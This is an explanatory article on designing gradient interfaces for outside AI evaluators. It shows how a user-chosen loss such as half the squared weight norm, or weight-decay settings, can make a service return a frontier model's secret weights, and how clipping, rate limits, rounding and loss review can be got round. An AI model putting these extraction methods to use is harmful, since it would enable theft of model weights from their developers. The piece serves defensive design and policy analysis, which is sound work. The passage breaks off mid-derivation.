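# When researchers choose the loss function: how gradient interfaces can disclose model weights, and how they can be designed not to

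## What is a gradient interface, and who wants one?

A gradient interface is a service that computes gradients on a machine-learning model with secret weights and gives outside users those gradients or something derived from them. The weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that define the model. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone with a copy can run the model without going through its developer. A gradient measures how a result would change if the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and outside researchers want them to study existing models, for instance to search for inputs that defeat a safeguard or to trace which internal features drive an answer.

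Nearly every gradient depends on the model's weights, so a service that returns one discloses something about them. How much it discloses depends largely on the loss function, the formula whose gradient the service computes. A user who is allowed to write any loss function can choose half the sum of the squared weights, whose gradient is the weights themselves.

### A model with three weights

Take a model that turns one number, x, into another, y, in two steps:

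h = max(0, u·x)

y = v·h + b

The model's parameters are u, v and b. People who worry about stolen weights call all three weights, though textbooks often call b a bias and use "weight" only for the multipliers u and v. The value h is an activation, a number the model computes on the way to its answer. Let u = 3, v = 0.5 and b = 1. Then the input x = 2 gives h = 6 and y = 4.

A loss function turns the model's behaviour, or its parameters, into a single number to minimise. If the right answer for this input is t = 2, a common choice is half the squared error, L = ½(y − t)², which comes to 2. Training looks for values of u, v and b that bring L down, and for that it needs the rate at which L responds to each of them. Backpropagation computes those rates. It is the chain rule of calculus, worked from the output back towards the input, with each step reusing earlier results:

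| Derivative | Calculation | Value | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ∂L/∂y | y − t | 2 | starting point |
| ∂L/∂b | 2 × 1 | 2 | parameter |
| ∂L/∂v | 2 × h | 12 | parameter |
| ∂L/∂h | 2 × v | 1 | activation |
| ∂L/∂u | 1 × x | 2 | parameter |
| ∂L/∂x | 1 × u | 3 | input |

The max(0, ·) makes no difference here because u·x is positive. Because the derivative with respect to v is 12, a small rise in v raises the loss by about 12 times as much. At v = 0.51, the output is 4.06 and the loss is about 2.12. A training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its derivative. With a step size of 0.01, the parameters become 2.98, 0.38 and 0.98, the output falls to about 3.24, and the loss drops from 2 to about 0.77.

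The parameter gradient is the list of derivatives with respect to u, v and b, here (2, 12, 2), and it always has one entry per model parameter. The activation gradient, here 1, is the derivative with respect to the internal value h. The input gradient, here 3, is the derivative with respect to x. A language model's input is text, and a derivative with respect to a word is undefined, so its input gradient is taken with respect to the embedded tokens, the vectors into which the model first converts each piece of text.

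These objects differ greatly in size. In a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters and embedding vectors of length 4,096, the parameter gradient has 7 billion entries regardless of prompt length, while the input gradient for a 100-token prompt has 409,600.

### Why share gradients and keep the weights?

Letting people use a model without giving them a copy is called structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents harmful use and stops the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. He starts from the observation that a file of model weights is both information, which people can read and copy, and a tool, which they can run on suitable hardware. Structured access lets people use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild it. OpenAI did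 this with GPT-3 by putting it behind an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the developer's servers.

Shevlane gave several reasons for not simply publishing part of the information. A developer cannot take back what it has disclosed, and recipients can pass it on. He also thought no amount of disclosure would allow only beneficial uses. But he did not want blanket secrecy either. In one of his examples, which comes close to a gradient interface, academics run interpretability tests at arm's length on an otherwise private model to probe how it works inside.

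Gradients don't fit neatly into Shevlane's division. A parameter gradient is an output of the model, like a chatbot's reply, but it contains one number for each weight and depends on the weights' values. Whether a gradient interface still counts as structured access in his sense depends on whether the user can reconstruct the weights from what it returns.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside evaluation, including model theft and "capability reconstruction". The list draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, held for a Google-supported project at the British defence think tank RUSI. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary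 information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work.

A stricter arrangement is an enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment in which code can use secret weights while rules restrict what anyone may export. The researcher's code runs inside the enclave with the weights, and the gradients can stay there. Enclaves usually offer attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running, so each side can check that the other has not altered it.

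### Who asks for gradients

The demand comes mainly from people who want to study models rather than just use them. In mid-2026 a forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argued that outside safety researchers should have the same model access as a laboratory's own staff. The candidates it listed included evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, academic groups and interpretability researchers. The author cared most about access to strong models as research assistants, and did not expect a lack of fine-tuning access (further training on one's own data) to hold outsiders back much. One commenter replied that studying models is about as important, and that fine-tuning services and interfaces to model internals matter much more for that work. A 2023 study by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager had already investigated what access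 researchers need.

The same commenter expected AI companies to do some of the engineering anyway, arguing that they will want systems that stay safe even if an adversary obtains an employee's access. The commenter thought interfaces hardened for that purpose would be cheaper to open to outsiders, but conceded that fine-tuning services might still leak intellectual property.

For a more systematic account of what evaluators might receive, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels, each combining a depth of model access with an amount of information and a length of time:

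- AL1 is black-box access. Evaluators send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning, and can test versions without the usual safety training.
- AL2 adds grey-box access: log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens), control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data.
- AL3 is white-box access, with full access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), and fine-tuning with a custom loss function.

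At AL2 the evaluator chooses the training data, and at AL3 the evaluator also chooses the formula. Charnock and colleagues expected AL3 to give the most accurate evaluations, because attacks that work on a model's internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that prompting misses. They also gave their strongest warning about AL3, writing that access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering easier and might let an evaluator recover internal parameters, embedding layers or even the weights.

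Their remedy is to serve white-box access through an API, so that parameters never leave the developer's servers, or to have evaluators work on site. They also mention enclaves, but caution that such tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. The API protects the weights only if its replies do not contain them, and the replies would contain them if the API returned the full gradient of any loss a user wrote. Charnock and colleagues put both "gradients" and "custom loss function" on the AL3 list but do not settle whether an evaluator may combine them.

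A service that returns gradients but withholds weights falls somewhere between two of RUSI's categories. Hurel and colleagues defined grey-box access as limited visibility of components such as logits or activations, and white-box access as full access to weights, architecture, training data and documentation.

### Does the EU Code require gradient access?

Charnock and colleagues tied their access levels to the European Union's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to the AI Act. They read the Code as setting three standards for "appropriate" access: AL1 matches "best practice", the minimum; AL2 matches "the state of the art"; and AL3 matches the "more innovative" methods beyond it. They added that meeting one of the lower standards does not guarantee compliance, and that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

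The relevant chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is more explicit about gradients. Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", chains-of-thought and other technical details. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators, except where the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or where the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

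That wording lists gradients alongside chains-of-thought without ranking them, although Charnock and colleagues put chains-of-thought two levels lower. Its three standards are alternative ways to achieve a purpose. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares the Code with the practice of eight companies, gives activations, gradients and logits as examples of adequate access. An evaluator could argue from the glossary that if a method of risk assessment cannot work without gradients, access to them is "necessary" and therefore appropriate, whatever other companies do. This seems closer to the text than treating gradients as optional. A developer could reply that the same appendix tells signatories to weigh the security risks of deeper access. The clause also does not specify who chooses the loss.

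The security appendices, by contrast, require companies to have every software interface that touches unreleased parameters reviewed for data leakage, and to harden such interfaces with methods "such as output rate limiting". Companies must also use confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, "as appropriate". Rate limits are poorly suited to parameter gradients because a full gradient has as many entries as the weights. A cap on volume low enough to stop someone downloading the weights would also block an honest request for a full gradient.

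### What evaluators received in 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. Companies had at various times provided fine-tuning on custom data, some control over sampling, and log-probabilities. Time was also short. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Later in 2026, according to a commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, METR said that OpenAI had given it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol for testing before release. Such access removes safeguards from the outputs but doesn't necessarily include access to the model's internals.

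In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a broader arrangement, in which "embedded evaluators" would work inside the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic described the evaluators' access as comparable to an employee's, allowing them to observe training and talk with staff, and acknowledged that standards for access were unsettled. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reports differ on whether that access excludes model architecture. The Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* said architecture was off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, listed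 architecture only among the details that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because a parameter gradient usually comes as arrays for each layer, and their dimensions reveal much of the architecture. A strict bar on architecture would rule out returning a gradient in that form.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors and provided for a secure on-site environment. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, including model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The individual arrangements are narrower:

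- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company with "scoped rules of access", in the words of Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access that includes sampling from checkpoints, according to the OpenAI text reproduced by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
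- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals. It has announced "deep access", a phrase that Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised as undefined.

None of these press accounts of the September commitments and what followed mentions gradients, and neither does OpenAI's list of resources as ITPro quoted it, so an evaluator who wanted gradients could not cite a public promise from these accounts. Some of the evaluators may still have them. Anyone who can run training code on a checkpoint can compute any gradient they like, and Mother Jones quoted METR's view from October that independent experiments would ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to an employee's. Goodfire's work could well involve gradients too.

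The terms "employee-level" and "white-box" each combine two decisions that a developer can make separately, namely what the user may ask for and what leaves the server. An assessor in a locked-down room might be allowed to compute any gradient but take out only a written finding. A remote user might receive full gradients, but only of losses the provider has chosen. A developer can limit what users ask for by restricting the permitted losses, and can limit what leaves the server by returning only input gradients or a few summary numbers. An enclave can limit the output further. If neither requests nor outputs are limited, the user can ask for the weights and receive them.

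## Why can a chosen loss make the gradient equal the weights?

Asking for the weights takes one line of algebra. Write θ for the full list of a model's parameters, θ₁ to θₙ, and take half the sum of their squares as the loss:

L = ½‖θ‖² = ½(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

The norm ‖θ‖ is the length of θ as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so L = ½‖θ‖² is half the sum of the squared parameters. If every parameter except θ₁ is held fixed, the other squares are constant, and the derivative of L is the derivative of ½θ₁², which is θ₁. The same is true for every other parameter, so the gradient is (θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ), which is θ. Without the ½, the gradient would be 2θ, and the user would have to halve it.

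Suppose a model has weights θ = (0.8, −1.5, 0.3). The loss L is half the sum of their squares, so L = (0.64 + 2.25 + 0.09)/2 = 1.49. If the first weight rises by 0.01 to 0.81, L rises by about 0.008, which is 0.8 times the change in the weight. If the second rises by 0.01 to −1.49, L changes by about −0.015, which is −1.5 times the change in the weight. The full gradient is (0.8, −1.5, 0.3), the same as θ.

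This result doesn't depend on what the model does, and the service can compute the gradient without running the model. The loss contains no prompt or correct answer, so anyone monitoring prompts for signs of misuse would have none to check.

Gradient software handles such a loss like any other. Backpropagation follows every route from the parameters to the loss. With an ordinary loss, the only route runs through the model's outputs. A loss that also uses the parameters directly creates a second route, and the software adds the gradients from both.

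### Hiding the term in an ordinary loss

A provider might refuse a loss that consists only of the squared norm, but the term also has a legitimate use. Statisticians have added it to regressions since 1970 to keep the coefficients small, and machine-learning engineers add it for the same reason or get a similar effect from weight decay. A user could therefore submit an ordinary task loss plus λ·½‖θ‖², with a coefficient λ that the user chooses. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so if the task loss alone has the gradient g, the provider returns g + λθ.

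The three-parameter model from the introduction had u = 3, v = 0.5 and b = 1, and its squared-error loss had the gradient (2, 12, 2). Two requests on the same input give:

| Request | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | (2, 12, 2) |
| λ = 1 | (5, 12.5, 3) |
| Difference | (3, 0.5, 1) |

The difference between the two replies is exactly (u, v, b), although neither reply looks like the weights. This works only if g is the same both times, so the user has to keep the data and any random settings fixed. A user who can make only one request can choose a large λ and accept a small error. With λ = 1,000, the reply is (3,002, 512, 1,002), and dividing by 1,000 gives (3.002, 0.512, 1.002).

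Averaging the gradient over a batch doesn't hide the weights either, because they are the same for every example. In a batch of 1,000, each example contributes its own g and an identical λθ, so averaging leaves λθ unchanged. Averaging is more useful against leaks of training data, because it mixes the examples' contributions and generally makes any one of them harder to pick out. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) demonstrated this kind of leak in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, where they reconstructed private training data from the gradients that participants in joint training exchange, matching images pixel by pixel and text token by token.

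Zhu and colleagues found that gradient pruning, which sets the small entries of a gradient to zero, was the most effective defence that did not change the training setup. Applied to the squared-norm gradient, pruning would remove the smallest weights and return the rest, much as engineers do to compress a model.

### Which other losses work?

The squared norm is convenient because its gradient needs no decoding, but many other formulas disclose as much. Any loss turns θ into some gradient F(θ). If the user knows the rule F and can run it backwards, the reply discloses θ. For the weights (0.8, −1.5, 0.3):

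| Loss | Gradient | What the gradient discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the sum of squares | (0.8, −1.5, 0.3) | Every weight |
| Sum of fourth powers | (2.048, −13.5, 0.108) | Every weight, after some arithmetic |
| Sum of cubes | (1.92, 6.75, 0.27) | The size of every weight, but not its sign |
| Sum of absolute values | (1, −1, 1) | The sign of every weight, but not its size |
| θ₁ + 2θ₂ + θ₃ | (1, 2, 1) | Nothing |

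For the fourth powers, each gradient entry is 4θᵢ³, so the user recovers the weight by dividing by 4 and taking the cube root. For example, an entry of −13.5 becomes −3.375 and then −1.5. The gradient for cubes reveals each weight's size but not its sign, and the gradient for absolute values reveals only the sign, so a user who requests both can combine them to recover the weights. A provider that compared each outgoing gradient with the stored weights would catch the first loss in the table but miss the second, as well as both gradients used in the subtraction.

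The last loss is linear. Its general form is c·θ, the inner product of the weights θ with a list of coefficients c, which means multiplying each weight by its coefficient and adding up the results. The gradient is c, which the user wrote and already knows. The value of the loss, however, depends on the weights. Here it is 0.8 − 3.0 + 0.3 = −1.9, and with c = (1, 0, 0) it is the first weight. Each request yields only one number, so reading out a whole model this way takes about as many requests as the model has parameters, which is three for the example and 70 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters.

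### What the interface has to allow

A squared-norm request discloses the weights if the loss can refer to the parameters and the interface returns each entry of the gradient with enough precision.

Ordinary training tools let a loss function depend directly on the model's weights. For losses that need more than predictions and targets, MathWorks' *Custom Loss Functions*, part of the documentation for a commercial deep-learning toolkit, tells the user to write a function that takes the network or its parameters as input. This is harmless when the user owns the model. On a remote service, the provider can limit what the function receives. Tinkex, a client library for model training, passes the user's loss function the training data and the log-probabilities, then differentiates the loss with respect to the log-probabilities. The function does not receive the weights θ, so the user cannot write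 ½‖θ‖² as the loss.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is at the other extreme. It is a shared research service that runs experiments on large models with public weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The researcher writes ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The NNsight software turns that code into a graph of operations, and NDIF runs the graph alongside the model and returns the values the code marked for saving. The code can compute gradients and even update weights. NDIF lists model parameters among the things users can access, so the weights are not secret.

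But Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also presented their design as a technical standard for structured access. The standard requires that users can express every experiment they could have run in PyTorch on their own hardware, which includes reading the weights. A developer that adopted this requirement unchanged for a closed model would disclose the weights, even if it didn't provide gradients.

Whether the user can recover the weights depends on what the service returns as well as on the loss. If the service returned only the norm of the gradient, the user in the running example would receive 1.726 and could not tell which three weights produced it. If it returned only the input gradient, the user would receive zeros, because ½‖θ‖² doesn't depend on the prompt. The user also has to know where each number belongs in the model, which the usual layer-by-layer arrays show.

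Precision is the easiest condition to meet. With the squared norm alone, each gradient entry is a weight, so a reply in the same number format as the stored weights can reproduce them exactly. Rounding is a bigger problem when the request also includes a task loss. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart. If an entry of the task gradient is 1,000 and the weight is 0.5, the sum 1,000.5 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting the task gradient gives 0 instead of 0.5. The user can avoid this by raising λ to 1,024. The sum is then 1,512, which bfloat16 can represent exactly, and subtracting 1,000 and dividing by 1,024 gives 0.5.

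### Does clipping help?

Clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. Engineers use it so that one odd example cannot dominate a training step, and it is also a standard ingredient of privacy-preserving training. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) uses the usual formula, in which the limit is c and the gradient g:

clipped gradient = min(1, c/‖g‖) · g

The norm of (0.8, −1.5, 0.3) is √2.98, or about 1.726. With a clipping limit of 1, the service divides each entry by 1.726 and returns (0.463, −0.869, 0.174). Clipping removes only the overall scale, so the user now has the weights up to a common factor. The second weight, for example, is still −1.875 times the first.

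A researcher can use the loss value to recover the scale that clipping removed. Services have a reason to return the loss, since researchers want to know whether it is rising or falling, and the training function in MathWorks' *Custom Training Loop Model Loss Functions* returns it together with the gradients. Since L = ½‖θ‖², a loss of 1.49 means the norm of the weights is √(2 × 1.49) = 1.726. Multiplying the clipped entries by this norm gives back 0.8, −1.5 and 0.3, apart from rounding.

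Withholding the loss value wouldn't make clipping effective, because the user also controls λ. With λ = 0.1, the gradient is (0.08, −0.15, 0.03). Its norm is about 0.17, well under the limit, so the service returns it unchanged and the user multiplies it by 10 to recover the weights. Clipping is useful mainly when combined with noise, because it stops the user from scaling up the weights until the noise is negligible.

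*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* is a case study of a related failure in a training system split between a trusted and an untrusted computer. The trusted computer mixed real rows of data with decoys and returned gradients to the untrusted one. Because the loss ignored the decoys, their gradients were exactly zero, and the pattern of zeros revealed which rows were real. The system had passed its privacy evaluation, yet the leak allowed attacks that recovered tokens despite clipping and noise. The secret in that system was data rather than weights, but part of the explanation applies to both. Clipping multiplies a whole gradient by one factor, so zeros stay zero and ratios don't change.

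### How large is the reply?

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Its parameter gradient has one entry per parameter, so it is also 140 gigabytes in the same format. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues similarly report that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory just to load at 16 bits. Many systems compute gradients at 32 bits, which would double the download without giving the user any more information about 16-bit weights.

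The squared-norm request therefore returns a copy of the weights, whereas published attacks on commercial models have to infer weights from outputs. For example, Carlini, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API access to recover one layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. This layer, the embedding projection matrix, converts the model's last internal values into scores for possible tokens. They recovered it "up to symmetries", meaning that their matrix could differ from the original in ways an outsider couldn't detect. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under 2,000 dollars in queries. A squared-norm gradient would have returned that layer and all the others without this ambiguity.

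A limit on the number of requests is suited to attacks that learn the weights gradually over many queries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of this kind of attack, in which outsiders extract approximate weights over time through an API. If the threat proves plausible, it calls for methods to detect such attempts and to rate-limit or otherwise restrict access. A request limit does almost nothing when the loss is the squared norm, because one request is enough to reveal the weights.

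A limit on the volume of data leaving the server does work. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, match the two limits to different threats. They say that weak rate-limiting makes it easier to reverse-engineer a model by systematic querying, and they recommend limiting bandwidth to make large-scale theft harder to carry out and easier to detect. Transferring 140 gigabytes takes about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day it takes 140 days, which gives somebody a chance to notice, but a full gradient requested for legitimate research would take just as long.

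### Has anyone pointed this out?

A short search of policy texts and the literature on model extraction and model access found no explicit statement of the squared-norm point. The calculation is simple, so somebody may well have written it down, or thought it too obvious to mention. But proposals for gradient access would be easier to judge if they included this point.

The closest passage is in Casper and colleagues (2024), *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who wrote that a ban on sharing weights is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to stop someone from reconstructing a model. They reasoned that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose much risk, and that other information can substitute for the weights, such as the product of a weight and the activation it multiplies. In the three-parameter model that product is v·h = 3, so a user who also knows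 that h = 6 can divide to get v = 0.5. The squared norm is a similar case, but the user doesn't need to divide.

Casper and colleagues also define "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors can indirectly run arbitrary white-box processes on a model but cannot directly access its parameters. Taking the gradient of ½‖θ‖² is a white-box process that returns the parameters, so the definition is consistent only if another rule limits what leaves the server. They propose letting developers object to particular requests and have the dispute adjudicated. That would catch a bare squared norm, but a reviewer might easily approve the same term multiplied by a small λ as routine regularisation.

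*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes a related category of attack, "direct gradient theft", in which an attacker uses openly available gradients to reconstruct a model's parameters or training data. The main setting is federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data and exchange updates. These participants usually have the current weights already, and several of the survey's examples concern leaked labels or text. The survey describes parameter theft as reconstruction from gradient information, but a user who writes the loss can make the gradient equal the weights and read them directly.

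In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) noted that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximately infer its weights without much difficulty. They left the inspection of model internals out of the research API they recommended, partly because it is so sensitive. They list inspecting parameters, inspecting the gradients of a given loss, and fine-tuning with a custom loss as separate types of access, and describe a custom loss as a way to add terms to a standard one. But the last two can together grant the first. A developer that returns the gradients of custom losses lets users read the parameters by requesting the gradient of the squared norm. Users cannot do this if the developer allows custom losses in fine-tuning but returns gradients only for losses it chose itself.

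## Can weight decay or a returned training update disclose the same thing?

Weight decay can disclose the secret weights if it acts on them and the service returns how they changed. It shrinks each weight in proportion to its size at every training step. It is usually an optimiser setting, separate from the loss, so a provider can restrict the loss and overlook the decay. Thinking Machines' *Loss functions in Tinker* explains that Tinker, a commercial training service, keeps the weights out of custom losses, but the optimiser settings in the company's *tinker.types.AdamParams* include weight decay. Whether such a setting discloses anything depends on whether the weights it shrinks are secret and what the user can download.

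Suppose a service trains the secret weights themselves, on a loss the provider has fixed, and sends the user the change. With a learning rate η (the step size), a decay coefficient λ and a task gradient g, one step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by

change = −η(g + λθ)

The bracketed term is the gradient of a task loss plus a squared-norm penalty. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) call it well known that, for plain gradient descent, weight decay and a squared-norm penalty produce identical steps once the coefficient is rescaled by the learning rate. A user who can set λ can therefore add the penalty that the provider kept out of the loss.

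To isolate θ, the user has to remove g, for example by making the loss constant. Even when the user can't choose the loss function, the training data can make the loss constant. Training data often includes a weight for each token, so that the model learns to predict the answer but not the prompt. If every token weight is zero, the loss is zero whatever the model outputs, so g is zero too. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the change is then −0.001θ. For model weights (0.8, −1.5, 0.3), the service returns (−0.0008, 0.0015, −0.0003), and the user multiplies by −1,000 to recover them.

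A provider might reject batches with no gradient. The user can then run an ordinary batch twice with different decay. The three-parameter model from the introduction, with weights (3, 0.5, 1) and task gradient (2, 12, 2), gives:

| Run, with η = 0.01 | Returned change |
| --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | (−0.02, −0.12, −0.02) |
| λ = 0.1 | (−0.023, −0.1205, −0.021) |
| Difference | (−0.003, −0.0005, −0.001) |

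The difference is −0.001 times the weights. Both runs must start from the same weights and stop after one step, because after that the two models have different weights and therefore different gradients. With a constant loss, a longer run only makes the signal larger. Each step keeps 99.9% of every weight, so after 1,000 steps the returned change is about −0.63 times the starting weights.

### When does rounding hide the decay?

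A change of one thousandth of a weight may be too small for the number format to record. *Collage* (2024), which proposes a method for low-precision training, lists 23 fraction bits for 32-bit numbers and 7 for bfloat16. In 32-bit storage, the gap between neighbouring numbers is at most about one eight-millionth of the weight, so the change is more than 8,000 times the gap. The user recovers each weight to within about 0.01%, which is much finer than the spacing of bfloat16 numbers. If the weights started as bfloat16 numbers, rounding the estimate therefore gives the exact originals.

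If the service stores the weights in bfloat16 and updates them in place, the same change disappears. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, calculates that rounding removes any update smaller than 1/512 of a weight, and this one is only one thousandth. A weight of 0.8 is stored as 0.80078, the closest bfloat16 number, and the next one down is 0.79688. The decay step gives 0.79998, which rounds back to 0.80078. The same happens to every weight in the model, so the returned change is zero. More steps don't help, because each one starts from the same number.

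Ordinary training settings are far below the limit. *Collage* gives the example of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT model with a learning rate of 0.00012 and a decay of 0.1, where each step would shrink the weights by 0.0012%. Standard libraries apply decay directly to the stored weights, which according to *Collage* works in 32-bit arithmetic but is usually ineffective in bfloat16. *Collage* puts the smallest usable value of ηλ at about 0.0039, or 1/256. When ηλ is between Singh's 1/512 and 1/256, only some weights change.

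Rounding is still a poor safeguard. A user who controls both η and λ can set ηλ = 0.5, which halves every weight. Halving is exact in bfloat16 (except for extremely small numbers), so the returned change is exactly −½θ.

The rounding also discards useful training, so engineers have good reason to remove it. They usually do this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Singh fine-tuned models that control robots with and without a master copy. For the model π0.5, the copy raised task success from 89.0% to 97.7% at the default learning rate and from 5.1% to 80.9% at a tenth of that rate, though the models at the lower rate were undertrained. Singh did not measure disclosure, but a copy that preserves small updates also keeps small decay steps.

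Exporting only a bfloat16 version of the 32-bit master copy delays the disclosure. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes how updates accumulate in the master copy until the rounded version changes. With weight decay of 0.1% per step and a constant loss, four steps are enough to change the rounded value of every weight that started as a bfloat16 number.

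Another remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, found that it let 16-bit training match 32-bit accuracy in five of seven applications. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) uses it to speed up reinforcement learning. The weight 0.80078 would drop to the next number down about one time in five. A user could estimate that weight to within 1% by averaging the replies from roughly 39,000 one-step runs, but raising λ would be much easier.

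### Does the optimiser matter?

Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, and the two differ in how much the first step discloses. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep a running average m of each parameter's gradient and another, v, of its square. After correcting both for having started at zero, they move the parameter by

−η · m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a small number, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. At the first step the corrected averages are simply the gradient and its square. The ratio is then almost exactly +1 or −1, so the parameter moves by about η whatever the size of its gradient.

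If the weight decay penalty is part of the gradient and the task loss is constant, the gradient is λθ, and Adam's first step reveals little more than the sign of each weight. Raising λ doesn't reveal more, because Adam's steps don't depend on the scale of the gradient (Kingma and Ba).

Loshchilov and Hutter objected to this arrangement for a different reason. Adam divides the penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients decay less than they should. Their variant, AdamW, takes λθ out of the gradient and subtracts it separately. In the form that *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) uses, the change is −η times the sum of Adam's ratio and λθ. With a constant loss the ratio is zero and the change is −ηλθ, as in plain gradient descent. For the weights (0.8, −1.5, 0.3), with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1:

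| Optimiser | Change after one step |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | (−0.0008, 0.0015, −0.0003) |
| Adam, penalty in the gradient | (−0.01, 0.01, −0.01) |
| AdamW | (−0.0008, 0.0015, −0.0003) |

Subtracting one run from the other also works for AdamW, since λ doesn't affect the ratio in the first step. Clipping the gradient doesn't change the decay, which is no longer part of the gradient. A provider can also switch between the two rows by accident, because PyTorch's *Adam* puts the penalty in the gradient by default and a single Boolean option, `decoupled_weight_decay`, takes it out. Providers have a reason to prefer the version that discloses more, since Loshchilov and Hutter reported 15% lower test error, in relative terms, for AdamW on image classification.

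A provider also can't rely on Adam to hide the sizes of the weights, because the sign-only result depends on ε being tiny and on stopping early. With ε = 0.1, the second weight has a gradient of −0.15 and a ratio of −0.15/(0.15 + 0.1) = −0.6. A user who sees −0.6 can work backwards to the gradient, −0.15, and then to the weight, −1.5. In a longer run, the penalty alone pulls every weight towards zero, so the total change eventually gets close to −θ. At η = 0.01, the weight 0.3 needs at least 30 steps to reach zero and the weight −1.5 needs at least 150.

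### Low-rank adapters

Many fine-tuning services leave the secret weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in W. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so training begins from the original model.

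Weight decay applied only to A and B does not disclose W. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) shows that when both factors decay, the decay term for their product is −[1 − (1 − ηλ)²]BA, which shrinks BA by about 0.2% per step for ηλ = 0.001. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects the rate to 0.1% to match ordinary training. Neither formula contains W. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) likewise treats decay on the factors as equivalent to a penalty on their product. A user who downloads the adapter already has A and B, so this decay gives them no new information, although the task gradient still depends on W.

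A penalty on the merged matrix would be different. A researcher might ask for one to imitate full fine-tuning, where decay acts on all of W. The penalty is ½‖W + BA‖², half the sum of the squared entries. If B changes by a small amount dB, the merged matrix changes by dB·A, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to B:

(W + BA)Aᵀ

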